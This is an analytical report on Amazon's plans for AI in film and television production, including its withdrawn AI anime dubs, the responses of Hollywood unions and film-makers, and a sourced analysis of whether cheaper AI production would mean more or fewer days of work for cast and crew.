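Studios were using computer-generated figures to fill the battles of *Game of Thrones* and the Marvel films long before they turned to AI, AFP noted. AI makes digital crowds cheaper, so more productions can afford to do without extras. A series on a modest budget that once hired 200 people for a day because digital crowds cost too much may now find it cheaper to use AI.

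Bouciegues did not think stunt work would disappear. He said audiences could "still tell" when they were watching effects, and he pointed to Tom Cruise's films as proof of what real stunts add. He expected the job to become "smaller and more precise", and he thought the best outcome was to mix human performers with AI for sequences too dangerous to stage in the old way. The objection to AI is weakest for such sequences, because a digital figure can take a fall that might injure a person. It is much stronger for simple stunts, such as a pedestrian stepping out of the way of a car, where using AI mostly just saves money.

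Stunt performers do not appear to have spoken publicly about Amazon's plan in 2026. Bouciegues's remarks show what worried them before the strike ended with a contract that set rules for digital replicas, not what they think of the tools Amazon built later.

### Amazon's AI anime dubs

Voice actors had a grievance against Amazon ten weeks before the February report. English dubs of anime are a regular source of work for American voice actors, and on 28 November 2025 viewers began to post about English dubs on Prime Video labelled "AI beta". The dubs appeared on the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*, according to Hodgkins in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*. These titles also had AI dubs in Latin American Spanish, as did the series *Vinland Saga*.

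Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* reported that Amazon had been piloting "AI-aided" dubbing on 12 licensed films and series since March. Amazon released the new dubs without announcing them. Clips spread quickly, largely because the voices stayed flat in the most dramatic scenes, and the National Association of Voice Actors called the dubs "AI slop".

Daman Mills, a voice actor whom Amazon had previously hired for an anime film, called the *Banana Fish* dub a "massive insult to us as performers". The series was more than seven years old, so Amazon could not cite a tight schedule. Mills argued that it could not cite expense either, because anime pays its voice actors so little. In another post, quoted by the games site Aftermath, he said Amazon paid English voice actors $125 to $150 an hour at most, even at union rates. That is one performer's figure,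 but if it is roughly right, the saving on a 24-episode series would be negligible for Amazon.

The Japanese publisher Kadokawa said it had not approved an AI dub of *No Game, No Life Zero* "in any form", and Sentai Filmworks, the film's American distributor, said it was "not aware in advance". Sentai had released the film in 2017 with an English dub by human actors, and the credits on Prime Video still named those actors although the voices were not theirs. Kadokawa is the majority owner of Anime News Network, which published Hodgkins's article and disclosed the ownership there.

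Amazon had removed the English dubs by 3 December. Hodgkins found only one Spanish dub left, for *Vinland Saga*, but Gizmodo's *Amazon Quietly Rolls Back Its AI Anime Dubs After Massive Backlash* had earlier reported several. According to a headline linked from GamesRadar+'s *After widespread criticism for the use of AI voice actors*, the company was "seemingly doubling down" on AI anime dubs but had deleted a job listing after five days.

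The case against the AI dubs is stronger for *No Game, No Life Zero* than for *Banana Fish*. *No Game, No Life Zero* already had a good English dub and did not need another. Prime Video had previously offered *Banana Fish* in English only with subtitles, so an AI dub helped viewers who cannot read subtitles comfortably. It replaced no existing recording, though it made it less likely that anyone would pay for a human one.

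The dubs are a fair reason for caution about Cheng's promises, even though the promises came later and nothing links the dubs to AI Studio. Amazon released AI voices to customers before performers, or even some of the companies whose names were on the film, knew about them. It backed down within a week, which suggests that public anger can restrain the company when the result is bad and everyone can hear it, but an AI crowd that nobody notices wouldn't provoke that anger.

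### Jobs, quality, training data and distrust

After the dubs, many people commented on Amazon's use of AI under their own names, and critics used many of the same arguments again in response to the February plan and later events.

Inverse argued that an AI dub takes a person's job whether the dub is good or bad. It said AI work is easy to reject while it is poor, but "it won't be bad forever". IBTimes UK applied the same argument to the February plan and linked the plan to Amazon's corporate job cuts, which added to fears that efficiency would mean less work for people.

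UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script* reported on 8 October 2026 on a panel where Jillian Arnold, a technology officer at the crew union IATSE, said that editors, effects artists and technicians would accept new tools, but not if companies used them to eliminate their skilled work. The film scholar Miranda Banks said at the same event that AI had "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush". A worker who has lost income therefore cannot simply assume that AI is the cause. None of the reported remarks was about Amazon.

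The easiest complaint to make about the dubs was that they were bad. The A.V. Club's *Amazon's AI anime dubbing fiasco* called them "positively awful" and compared them to the most wooden human acting, and Gizmodo used ruder language. This complaint will probably be the shortest-lived, because it will no longer apply if the results improve. Cheng has said he wants audiences to be unable to tell AI images from others. If Amazon succeeds, only the objections about work, consent and pay will remain.

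The actress Ellen Crawford, who represented SAG-AFTRA on the same October panel, objected to the use of performances as training data, regardless of the quality of the results. "Our faces and voices are not raw data points for an algorithm," she said. A better model would not resolve her complaint, and might aggravate it if the improvement came from training on more performances that nobody had paid for.

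Distrust of Amazon grew in June 2026, when the studio dropped *Artificial*, its film about the head of OpenAI, after Amazon had invested in that company. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, wrote that Amazon had given no reason and that Hollywood was "bound to be suspicious". (Cheng here is the journalist Roger Cheng, not Amazon's Albert Cheng.) The suspicion is that Amazon will let its large financial interest in AI determine which films people see. This is unproven, and studios also abandon finished films for reasons of cost or taste. But Cage cited the same investment four months later in explaining why he and Amazon did not suit each other.

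Despite these objections, studios were partnering with AI start-ups and using AI more openly by July 2026, while insisting that the creative process would not change, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026).

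## The case for accepting AI under negotiated rules

Many people in Hollywood share the objectors' fears but expect studios to use AI anyway, so they think workers should bargain over consent, pay and limits on its use. The unions have done the most to develop this position, but their statements on it are about AI across the industry, not Amazon's plan in particular.

In 2023, Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argued for negotiated rules while defending the contract that ended the actors' strike. "We can't stop the advance of technology," he said in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language*, comparing AI to the printing press and the atom bomb. The union's strategy was to use what power it had to steer how companies introduced AI. He said no other union had won a ban. A ban would also bind only the companies that signed the contract, so competitors that hadn't signed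 could keep using AI.

SAG-AFTRA and some of its members also see benefits in digital replicas made with consent, according to the law firm Loeb's *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions* (2026). A replica could earn an actor extra income and let them accept two jobs with clashing dates, appear in a film after death, or perform an impossible or unsafe stunt. But consent protects only the performer whom the studio copies, and an actor who loses a role to a star's replica has no say.

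### Why the actors' union did not wait for Congress

In March 2026 Crabtree-Ireland told a union summit in Washington that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

The dates support the first half of that claim. SAG-AFTRA won rules on digital replicas in November 2023, five months after its talks began, though it had to strike for 118 days to get them. Congress has moved more slowly on the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a federal property right in their own voice and likeness, which they could license. The 2026 version was the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Sen. Blackburn's office, but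 the full Senate and the House still had to vote.

There is less evidence that bargaining has worked best. The 2023 contract required companies to tell the union if they used a synthetic performer, and by January 2026 the union had received "zero notices", according to Gizmodo's *SAG-AFTRA Is Keeping an Eye on the Disney/OpenAI Deal*. The rule may have discouraged producers from using them, synthetic performers may not yet have been good enough to cast, or someone may have used one without reporting it.

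SAG-AFTRA wants the federal law as well because its contracts do not bind a stranger who copies an actor's voice at home. More than 16,000 of its members signed an open letter supporting the bill, according to Rep. Salazar's office, which also lists Disney, OpenAI and the Motion Picture Association, Amazon's trade body, among the bill's backers. Studios also have reasons to oppose unauthorised copies of their stars, so this is one of the easier points for the two sides to agree on. Agreeing on what a studio owes the performers it hires is harder, and the union would still need its contracts to settle their pay.

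SAG-AFTRA's support for federal action carries some risk. In March 2026 the union said it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's policy framework for AI, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework*. Under the framework, Congress would pass a law against the abuse of digital replicas but would also stop states from making their own AI rules. Performers could have less protection if Congress overrode the states and then failed to pass the NO FAKES Act.

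SAG-AFTRA also agreed with the administration that courts, not new laws, should decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Actors seldom own the copyright in their films, so a victory in court would mostly benefit studios. The union chose instead to bargain for a share of the licensing revenue. Its 2025 commercials contract already required advertisers to get the union's consent before letting another company train AI on an advertisement. Crabtree-Ireland said in No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future* that the union had also wanted a limit on training in the 2023 film and television contract but failed to get one despite the strike.

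### Two responses to Disney's deal with OpenAI

The actors' and writers' unions are both willing to bargain over AI, but they reacted very differently when Disney made a deal with OpenAI on 11 December 2025, eight weeks before Amazon's plan became public. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years for use in its video generator, Sora, and to show some of the resulting videos on Disney+. Disney also planned to buy a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The deal did not cover actors' faces or voices.

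In a letter to members, WGAE's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), the WGA's leaders accused OpenAI and other companies of having "stolen vast libraries" of work to train their systems. They wrote that Disney's deal with OpenAI "appears to sanction its theft of our work". They promised to meet Disney and find out how far users' videos would draw on members' writing.

SAG-AFTRA said it would "closely monitor" Disney's deal with OpenAI. In its statement, which Gizmodo's *Hollywood's Labor Unions Respond to Disney's Dystopian New AI Deal* printed in full, the union acknowledged that both companies had contacted it and promised to meet their obligations to performers. It also described months of "frank discussions" with OpenAI. It criticized Google rather than OpenAI, calling Google's safeguards against the misuse of performers' likenesses inadequate.

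The terms of the deal explain much of the difference. Disney licensed characters that writers had helped create, but withheld actors' faces and voices, which actors most want to control. SAG-AFTRA had also seen OpenAI give way to complaints before. OpenAI released Sora in September 2025 and restricted videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union complained, according to AP (2026).

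Neither union could stop the deal. The writers relied on their contractual right to meet the studio. The actors relied on assurances about the agreement, though Crabtree-Ireland admitted in January that he did not know its full details. Those assurances were not tested for long, because on 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and the two companies began to wind down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms, so the unions can expect to face the same choice again.

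### AI without job losses

A studio needs an actor's permission to copy their face, but set designers and sound mixers have no comparable permission to withhold. IATSE, the union that represents film crews, therefore makes protecting jobs a condition for accepting AI. Its *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023) states that AI "should not lead to job losses" and should be a tool that complements members' work. The union also wants training for members, pay when companies use their work to develop AI, and the same rights in jobs that involve AI as in those that do not.

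IATSE shares SAG-AFTRA's view of the law. In its principles, IATSE calls bargaining the main way to avoid waiting for legislation that "could take years or may never come at all". Jillian Arnold, president of its Local 695, made a more hopeful case to members in early 2026. Arnold (2026) wrote that "putting workers at the table" was how AI would come to improve jobs.

Some members thought the union had already failed to turn its principle into a contract. In July 2024 several film designers urged colleagues to reject IATSE's new agreement, according to TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract*. They complained that designers, unlike writers, could not refuse to use AI. The agreement barred producers from making an employee use AI prompts in a way that displaced another covered employee. Phil Saunders, who designed Iron Man's suits, called that clause unenforceable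 because the designers' local had no minimum staffing rule. A producer could hire two illustrators for three weeks where ten had once worked for three months, without anyone losing a job they already held.

A union insider replied that only members of the relevant local could operate an AI system that a studio brought in. The insider based this on what both sides said on the record during the talks. Saunders was not persuaded: "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist." Even if the insider was right, the rule would reserve the remaining work for members without guaranteeing how much remains. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, recommends that IATSE demand minimum staffing in its 2027 negotiations, which would address Saunders's point.

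The directors' condition is the hardest to reconcile with Amazon's plan. According to the DGA, Russ Hollander, the head of its staff, said in January 2025 that members wanted AI used as a creative tool and not "to cut jobs or to save money". Amazon's main stated reason for building its tools is to save money, so the company could use AI as a creative tool and still not meet the directors' condition.

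### Film-makers who set conditions

Steven Spielberg objected at SXSW in March 2026 to AI that replaces creative people, a position close to the unions'. He had not yet used AI on any of his films, and said of his writers' room that "all the seats are occupied", according to RTÉ's *Steven Spielberg says AI cannot replace creativity*.

Two months later, Spielberg was more specific, saying he was willing to use AI to scout locations but did not want it to dictate dialogue, camera placement or set design, according to New Kerala's *Steven Spielberg Warns AI Must Not Replace Writers' Creative Soul in Filmmaking* (2026). Amazon's tools for planning shots could meet this condition if the director chooses among the options, but not if the director accepts the first one the software produces. The condition is hard to write into a contract because it depends on how people behave on a production.

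A larger group, the Creators Coalition on AI, formed in December 2025 with 18 founders and more than 500 signatories. They included the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne, along with writers, producers, executives and crew members. Gordon-Levitt said the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of big AI companies and not from the technology, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The coalition described its position as "not a full rejection of AI" in a statement quoted by McCarty, in *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?*

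### Kathleen Kennedy's framework

The most detailed proposal from film-makers came from a group that had met in secret since November 2023. Kathleen Kennedy, the former president of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, organised the meetings. The group published its first document, *Human Generative Workflows*, in *First Look* on 20 August 2026 (Rushfield, 2026).

The group argues in the document that the word "AI" covers too many things to be useful in a negotiation. A tool that cleans up a noisy recording and a machine-made performance that replaces an actor both count as AI, so asking whether a film "used AI" reveals very little. The group proposes sorting the uses of AI that appear in the finished film by how much control an artist has.

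| Form of use | What it covers | The group's view of copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and embedded AI | Routine tasks with a correct answer, such as removing noise or a stunt wire | Generally available |
| Human Generative Workflows | Generative models that artists direct closely, often after training them on their own artwork | Available |
| Machine Generative | Faces, voices, performances or stories made from prompts in place of human creative work | Probably not available |

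The group's main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by Connie He. Her team painted the artwork, trained small models on it and made rough animation for the models to follow. When a result was wrong, they painted over it and trained the model again. AI generated every frame, but about 45 people worked on the film. They included engineers and researchers from Google DeepMind, so the film is weak evidence of how many people a studio trying to save money would hire.

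The group's proposals are all voluntary. It asks the industry to adopt a shared vocabulary, which productions could eventually use in credits and paperwork for the unions. It wants talks on consent to begin with machine-generated versions of actors, where it thinks agreement is closest. It also suggests a small standing body, drawn from different parts of the industry, that would revise the definitions as the tools change.

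About 120 people attended the meeting that produced the document. Rushfield, who took part, says they included Oscar-winning film-makers, actors, studio executives and well-known figures from Silicon Valley. He names Mira Lane of Google, Jon Avnet of the DGA and the producer Bryn Mooser, among others. He had agreed not to reveal the full list and does not mention Amazon, so it is not publicly known whether the company took part.

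Amazon could easily adopt the document's vocabulary, since Project Nara already works with several of the programs it lists and keeps a record of human input. The framework would do less to help the workers who fear Amazon's tools most. A production could have an artist carefully direct every soldier in a generated army and still hire no extras. The document says that human generative workflows are not for replacing actors, but it deliberately leaves out consent, training data and what happens to displaced workers.

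### Do unions only manage the loss of jobs?

Critics on the left think this kind of bargaining concedes too much. In *SAG-AFTRA negotiations begin*, an article on the World Socialist Web Site, Hong (2026) argues that union leaders "act as an extension of management". Hong objects to the secrecy of the 2026 talks and says the 2023 consent clauses saved no jobs because they leave each worker to negotiate alone with an employer. Hong cites a 16.9 per cent fall in Los Angeles shooting days in 2025 as evidence of decline, and calls for committees of ordinary members to take over the struggle.

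The point about negotiating alone is strong, since few performers could refuse a waiver as Nicolas Cage did. The figures are less convincing, because shooting days also fall when studios make fewer programmes or film them elsewhere. Hong also calls consent the only protection in the 2023 contract, but the contract also required notice to the union about synthetic performers.

Crabtree-Ireland's 2023 defence answers part of this criticism. He argued that the union could not stop the technology, so it used its leverage to shape it. By 2026 he was talking about jobs as well as consent, saying in March, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans." After the new deal, he told AFP that the agreement's limits on synthetics fell short of a complete ban but were "a very strong disincentive" (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026).

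Hong does not want to ban AI either. The article says that under workers' control "the sky would be the limit" for the technology. The disagreement is about who should control AI and whether union leaders will fight for workers to control it, and a better consent clause would not resolve that.

### Can contracts keep up with the technology?

Hong also argues that protections lag behind the tools, and cites Seedance 2.0 as proof. Justine Bateman, an actress and director who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI, raised a similar worry about the 2023 deal, telling KCRW that synthetic performers, "the human-looking AI objects", created "a real problem". Less than three years later, the union made limiting synthetic performers one of its main aims in its next negotiations.

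SAG-AFTRA presented the 2023 rules as a starting point. According to the union's summary of his conversation with the chairman of a German actors' union, Crabtree-Ireland called them "the first step in an evolutionary process". He said SAG-AFTRA had already improved on them in an agreement with the AI voice company Replica Studios and was also bargaining with video-game companies and record labels. A protection won in one contract can become a demand in the next, and the union hoped this would happen with the limit on training in commercials.

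Waiting until the technology stabilized would probably have left workers worse off. According to Loeb, the AMPTP at first said in 2023 that it was too early to negotiate over AI because companies did not yet know how they would use it. If the unions had agreed, actors would have had no contractual rules on replicas when Amazon began building its tools. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that members felt more secure than in 2023 but still had "a very, very strong concern", especially because generative AI had advanced so much.

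The new contracts last four years, which gives AI more time to develop beyond what they cover. The writers gained the right to meet companies about AI twice a year instead of once, so they can raise new uses before 2030. But studios do not have to change anything after a meeting, and unions normally cannot strike while a contract is in force.

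## Whether cheaper production means more work or less

Union contracts set minimum pay for a day's work, but the number of days a studio offers depends mostly on how much it spends and on what. Cheng argues that AI will create more work because Amazon will put the savings into additional films and series. He made this argument most fully in a June 2026 interview with Masunaga for *Wide Shot*, the Los Angeles Times' entertainment business newsletter.

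### The figures Cheng has given

Cheng told Masunaga that AI could cut a show's cost in half, or almost to a fifth. In March he had told Axios that Amazon could fit "five movies into what we would typically spend on one", which assumes the larger saving. At half the cost, the same money would pay for two films.

Cheng said Amazon aims to spend "the same amount of money" and make more shows with it. He accepted that each crew may be smaller, but said Amazon would make more productions and finish them sooner, so jobs would come up more often and "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". He also expected AI to create different types of jobs.

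These are forecasts, and Amazon has published no budgets to support them. The lower end has some support from Netflix, which made 17 minutes of a documentary with AI twice as fast and at half the cost, according to Fortune (2026). But that footage is only part of the programme, and the saving on it does not halve the rest of the budget.

Other companies have reported much smaller gains. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders, who saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10 per cent in particular uses that year. McKinsey estimated that AI could affect about $10 billion of US spending on original programmes in 2030, roughly a fifth of the total. Even if AI made all of that work free, the industry's costs would fall by only a fifth. A series full of battles could save far more than the average, so Cheng's claim may hold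 for some shows but not for most.

### How spending turns into days of work

A simple formula helps to test the claim about jobs:

**Days of work = total spending × labour's share of spending ÷ average daily wage**

Labour's share is the part of the budget that pays the cast and crew, rather than things like travel, set materials, equipment and software. The formula does not include the number of shows, so if spending and wages stay the same, making more shows adds work only when labour's share rises.

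The following figures are an illustration, not Amazon's accounts. They assume an average wage of $1,000 a day.

| Productions | Total spending | Labour's share | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One show | $100 million | 60% | 60,000 |
| Five shows at $20 million each | $100 million | 60% | 60,000 |
| Five shows at $20 million each | $100 million | 40% | 40,000 |
| Five shows at $30 million each | $150 million | 40% | 60,000 |

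Cheng's cost figures are not enough to predict which of these outcomes to expect, because a show's cost can be halved with large or small cuts to labour. Suppose a $100 million show spends $60 million on labour, at $1,000 per day of work, and $40 million on everything else, and AI cuts the total to $50 million. If labour falls to $40 million and other costs to $10 million, two such shows provide 80,000 days of work, compared with 60,000 on the original show. If labour falls to $20 million and other costs to $30 million, two shows provide 40,000 days.

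The number of days worked also depends on the average wage. AI may replace many people on low daily rates, such as extras, while a studio hires a few well-paid specialists. Labour's share could then stay at 60 per cent even as the number of days fell. If the average rose from $1,000 to $1,500 a day, $60 million would pay for 40,000 days instead of 60,000.

### Amazon's best case

Amazon's case is strongest if AI mainly saves money on things other than people. Cheng told Masunaga that a production using AI can film on a soundstage, so "we don't need to go to London". Money that once paid for flights, hotels and building materials could pay for more actors and crew. Jon Erwin's move from Greece to a Los Angeles soundstage gives this some support, but his AI-generated crowds reduce the share of spending that goes to labour. Without his budgets, nobody outside the productions can tell which effect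 was larger.

Work could also grow if success led Amazon to spend more. In the illustration, a studio whose labour share had fallen to 40 per cent would need to raise its spending by half, to $150 million, to restore the original 60,000 days of work. Faster production could raise spending, because a series that returns every year instead of every two years needs a new budget twice as often.

New technology has raised film budgets before. The producer Bryn Mooser told McKinsey that the computer effects in *Jurassic Park* "changed the entire industry", and budgets eventually rose as studios used such effects to make more ambitious films. If film-makers treat AI the same way, they may spend the savings on larger productions.

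But McKinsey expected US spending on original programmes to fall by 2 per cent a year, before allowing for any effect of AI, as companies turned to sports rights and licensed shows. Over five years, spending would fall by almost 10 per cent, and days of work would fall by the same proportion if wages and labour's share of spending did not change. McKinsey also expected total viewing time to level off, so additional shows would have to compete for much the same hours.

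McKinsey found that when earlier technologies made production cheaper, distributors often kept most of the gain as profit. Seven buyers account for 84 per cent of US spending on programmes, which leaves producers with little power to demand a larger share. Amazon is both a producer and a distributor, so it can choose what to do with its savings. Cheng told Axios that the company was reinvesting them in more programmes, but no contract requires it to continue.

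Amazon said in November 2026 that it had doubled its investment in cast and crew since acquiring MGM in 2022. This is evidence that it has been willing to spend more on people, but weak evidence about AI's effect on work, because most of that period came before AI Studio existed. Spending can also rise through higher pay without adding any days of work.

### More jobs can mean fewer days

Cheng spoke of "job totals", but most people on a film set work from one temporary job to the next. Their income depends on both how often they get hired and how many days they work in a year.

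Suppose the original show employs 300 people for 200 days each, for a total of 60,000 days of work. Five smaller shows might each employ 100 people for 80 days. Amazon could then report 500 jobs instead of 300, although the total work had fallen to 40,000 days. If each person worked on two of the five shows, 250 people would each work 160 days. Cheng's prediction about job totals would be correct, but fewer people would be working, and for less of the year.

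Shorter jobs also mean more time spent looking for the next one. Many film workers qualify for union health insurance only if they work enough hours or earn enough in a set period, so a gap between productions can mean losing health coverage as well as wages.

The difference between jobs and days also affects how to read the most reassuring research on AI. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 creative professionals in California, none of whom described AI as having replaced an entire role. It had taken over particular tasks, such as removing wires from a shot, logging footage and rotoscoping (tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background). A salaried employee who no longer has to do these tasks may keep the same job and pay, but a freelance artist hired by the day may get fewer days.

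AI also creates work, because somebody has to check and correct its output. Otis College called the time this takes an "automation tax" and found that it often offset the time saved. Checking and correcting will probably take less time as the tools improve, although studios may respond by asking for more shots or higher quality.

### Film and television employment since 2022

Employment has fallen by more than a third since 2022. *Picture this* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) covers the whole country, while *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports figures from a Los Angeles County study. The Washington Times (2026) and TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* report counts by FilmLA, the region's film permit office.

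| Measure | 2022 | Latest figure in the source | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs | 289,100 (October) | 185,200 (February 2026, preliminary) | −36% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Los Angeles County film and television jobs | about 145,000 (peak) | 92,454 (2025 average) | −36% | Hall |
| Days of location filming in greater Los Angeles | 36,792 | 19,694 (2025) | −46% | The Washington Times |
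| Scripted productions filmed in Los Angeles County | 228 | 157 (2024) | −31% | TheWrap |

National employment rose by 13,500 in January 2026 and fell by 15,000 in February, so the size of the decline depends partly on which month the count ends. In Los Angeles, hours may have fallen further than jobs. The Washington Times put the number of film and sound jobs in Los Angeles County at about 142,000 in 2022 and 100,000 in late 2024, a drop of 30 per cent. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* finding that people behind the camera had worked 36 per cent fewer hours since 2022. The two figures may not cover the same workers and months.

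Los Angeles County has continued to lose film and sound jobs. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* (2026) reports that California's employment department recorded a loss of 6,700 over the year to May 2026.

### Why AI does not explain most of the decline

Some commentators have attributed these losses to AI. The Ankler's *Fade to Black* (2025) presented the loss of 41,000 film and television jobs in Los Angeles County as "subtraction by machine". People Matters reported the 6,700 lost jobs alongside film-makers' accounts of cutting animation costs by up to 90 per cent. Both employment figures are official, but they do not record why the jobs disappeared. The Ankler also cited an Amazon plan to automate about 75 per cent of its operations, but that plan concerns robots in the company's operational workforce and has little to do with film crews.

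The timing of the job losses is hard to reconcile with AI as the main cause. US production employment peaked in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By January 2023 it had fallen by 55,700, before either strike and long before studios had AI video tools good enough for a finished programme. Employment partly recovered that spring, fell again during the strikes, and never returned to its peak. About nine-tenths of the loss between the peak and February 2026 had occurred by August 2025, when Amazon launched AI Studio.

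Studios were also making fewer programmes. According to Hall, the number of US streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, as services competed for subscribers, then fell to 414 in 2025. Otis College found that subscription income did not cover the cost of this boom, so companies cut their budgets. If AI had been shrinking crews, jobs would probably have fallen faster than productions. In Los Angeles County, both fell by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because productions differ in size and many released in 2024 had been filmed earlier.

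Los Angeles has also lost work to other places. The county study attributed more than three-quarters of the fall in the county's film production since 2019 to a loss of market share. The county's share of streaming series dropped from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. At its 2019 share, it would have had about 143 of the 2025 series instead of about 98. California's high costs contributed. Prices there are about 11 per cent above the national average, according to Otis College, and housing costs are more than 50 per cent above it. Employment in Los Angeles falls whether a production cuts its workforce with AI or moves to London, but London gains work only from the move.

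Otis College tested the role of AI more directly, using three indices that rate occupations by how far AI could perform their tasks. Employment in the most exposed quarter of California's creative occupations, which included writers and artists, had grown since ChatGPT's release. It had fallen among actors and dancers, whom the researchers considered much less exposed. Across creative industries, greater exposure to AI was also not associated with worse job losses in California than elsewhere. The college concluded that AI was not responsible for the decline.

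That conclusion is reasonable for the period up to 2025, but the test has two weaknesses. AI-generated crowds and synthetic performers compete with background actors, so an index that rates actors as safe may miss the kind of replacement they fear most. The researchers also attributed half of California's 114,000 lost creative jobs to nationwide trends in creative industries. If AI had reduced film employment nationwide, its effect would be part of those trends, and comparing California with other states would not detect it.

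AI may therefore have eliminated some jobs without causing most of the decline, and its share of the losses could grow. Screen Daily (2026) reported that people in the industry already understood that AI was affecting animation jobs. At the same conference, Albie Hecht, who is making one of Amazon's three AI-assisted animated series, said his side of the business was hiring and that many of the new jobs would be in Los Angeles. He advised animators to learn AI quickly "before it uses you as a tool", and compared it to 3D animation and computer effects, which had also caused fear but created jobs.

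### AI vacancies and Amazon's corporate cuts

In late June 2026 the Los Angeles Times found that about 30 of 250 vacancies at the major studios were connected to AI, according to *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026). Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* excerpts the newspaper's article. Amazon wanted a senior executive to promote AI tools across its productions, and people to automate operations and classify programmes using language models. Disney and Netflix were also recruiting people to use AI in creative work, while Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony mostly wanted AI for marketing, distribution and studying audiences.

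None of the job openings was for building AI that writes scripts or creates synthetic actors. That fits Cheng's assurance that Amazon will keep using human writers and performers, but a studio can also buy such tools from another company.

The count supports Cheng's prediction of "different types of jobs" better than his prediction of more jobs. Thirty vacancies are few compared with the thousands of jobs Los Angeles lost in the preceding year, and the newspaper counted them at a single moment. Studios advertise office and technical posts this way, but they usually find actors and crew through agents, unions and personal contacts. The vacancies are therefore weak evidence of whether work on set is growing or shrinking.

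The roughly 30,000 corporate job cuts that Reuters reported have a similar limitation. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prepared employees for them in June 2025, when he wrote that the company would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs" and more people doing others, according to TheWrap.

Jassy's memo resembles Cheng's argument that AI changes the kinds of work people do. Large cuts in Amazon's corporate offices followed within months, which is a good reason not to assume that the company will turn every saving into new jobs. But a film studio can respond to lower costs by making another film, while an office department that needs fewer people for the same work may have no use for the rest. AI was also only one of Amazon's reasons for the cuts, so the full 30,000 doesn't measure AI's effect even within the offices.

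### Bringing production back to Los Angeles

Cheng told the AI on the Lot conference in May 2026 that AI was a "model that can bring production back to L.A.", according to Creative Tech Orbit. With digital backgrounds, a crew could use the city's soundstages for scenes that would once have required travel. Los Angeles also has a workforce experienced in film and is close to many of the companies developing AI.

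Cheng wanted California to help pay for this. The state gives tax credits to selected productions that film there, but Hayes, in *Amazon MGM Studios VP Albert Cheng*, quotes him as saying that such programmes "tend to be structured around very large productions". He asked the conference to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives" that smaller crews could use. In June he told Masunaga that Amazon had been "talking to a number of bodies" about extending the incentives. He did not name the bodies or describe a specific rule, and he suggested that nobody had yet taken charge of the idea.

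Tax credits can attract productions. Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that state-supported productions accounted for 40 per cent of scripted location filming in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, twice their share a year earlier. As a result, film and television shoots held roughly level, although total location filming, which includes commercials, fell to 4,171 days. Cheng's emphasis on smaller productions also has some support. Hall reported that the county gained market share only in films with budgets under $20 million, from 8.3 per cent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2022–2025.

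More work in Los Angeles would not necessarily mean more work overall. If Amazon moves a series there from London, California crews gain the jobs that British crews lose. If the series also needs fewer people after the move, total employment falls even as employment in Los Angeles rises.

The design of the credit would affect how much work the state got for its money. Suppose California refunded the same percentage of all spending on two $20 million shows, and each day of work cost $1,000. A show that spent 60 per cent of its budget on labour would provide 12,000 days of work, while one that spent 40 per cent would provide 8,000 for the same subsidy. A credit based only on local wages would pay the second show less. A credit that covered software and computing could subsidise services that Amazon's studio buys from Amazon's own cloud division.

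FilmLA's usual count of shoot days would be a poor measure of success. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) defines a "shoot day" as one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours. A crew of 20 counts the same as a crew of 300, and work on soundstages does not count. Amazon could fill the city's soundstages without adding any shoot days, or add many shoot days while employing fewer people.

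### The data that would settle the question

A proper test of Cheng's claim would need yearly figures from Amazon for the period before and after it adopted the tools:

- total spending on original films and series, and the number it made
- the share that went to cast and crew, including workers at outside effects companies
- spending on AI software and computing
- paid days and average pay in each occupation, with background actors and stunt performers listed separately
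- how many different people worked on the productions, how many days each person worked in the year, and where

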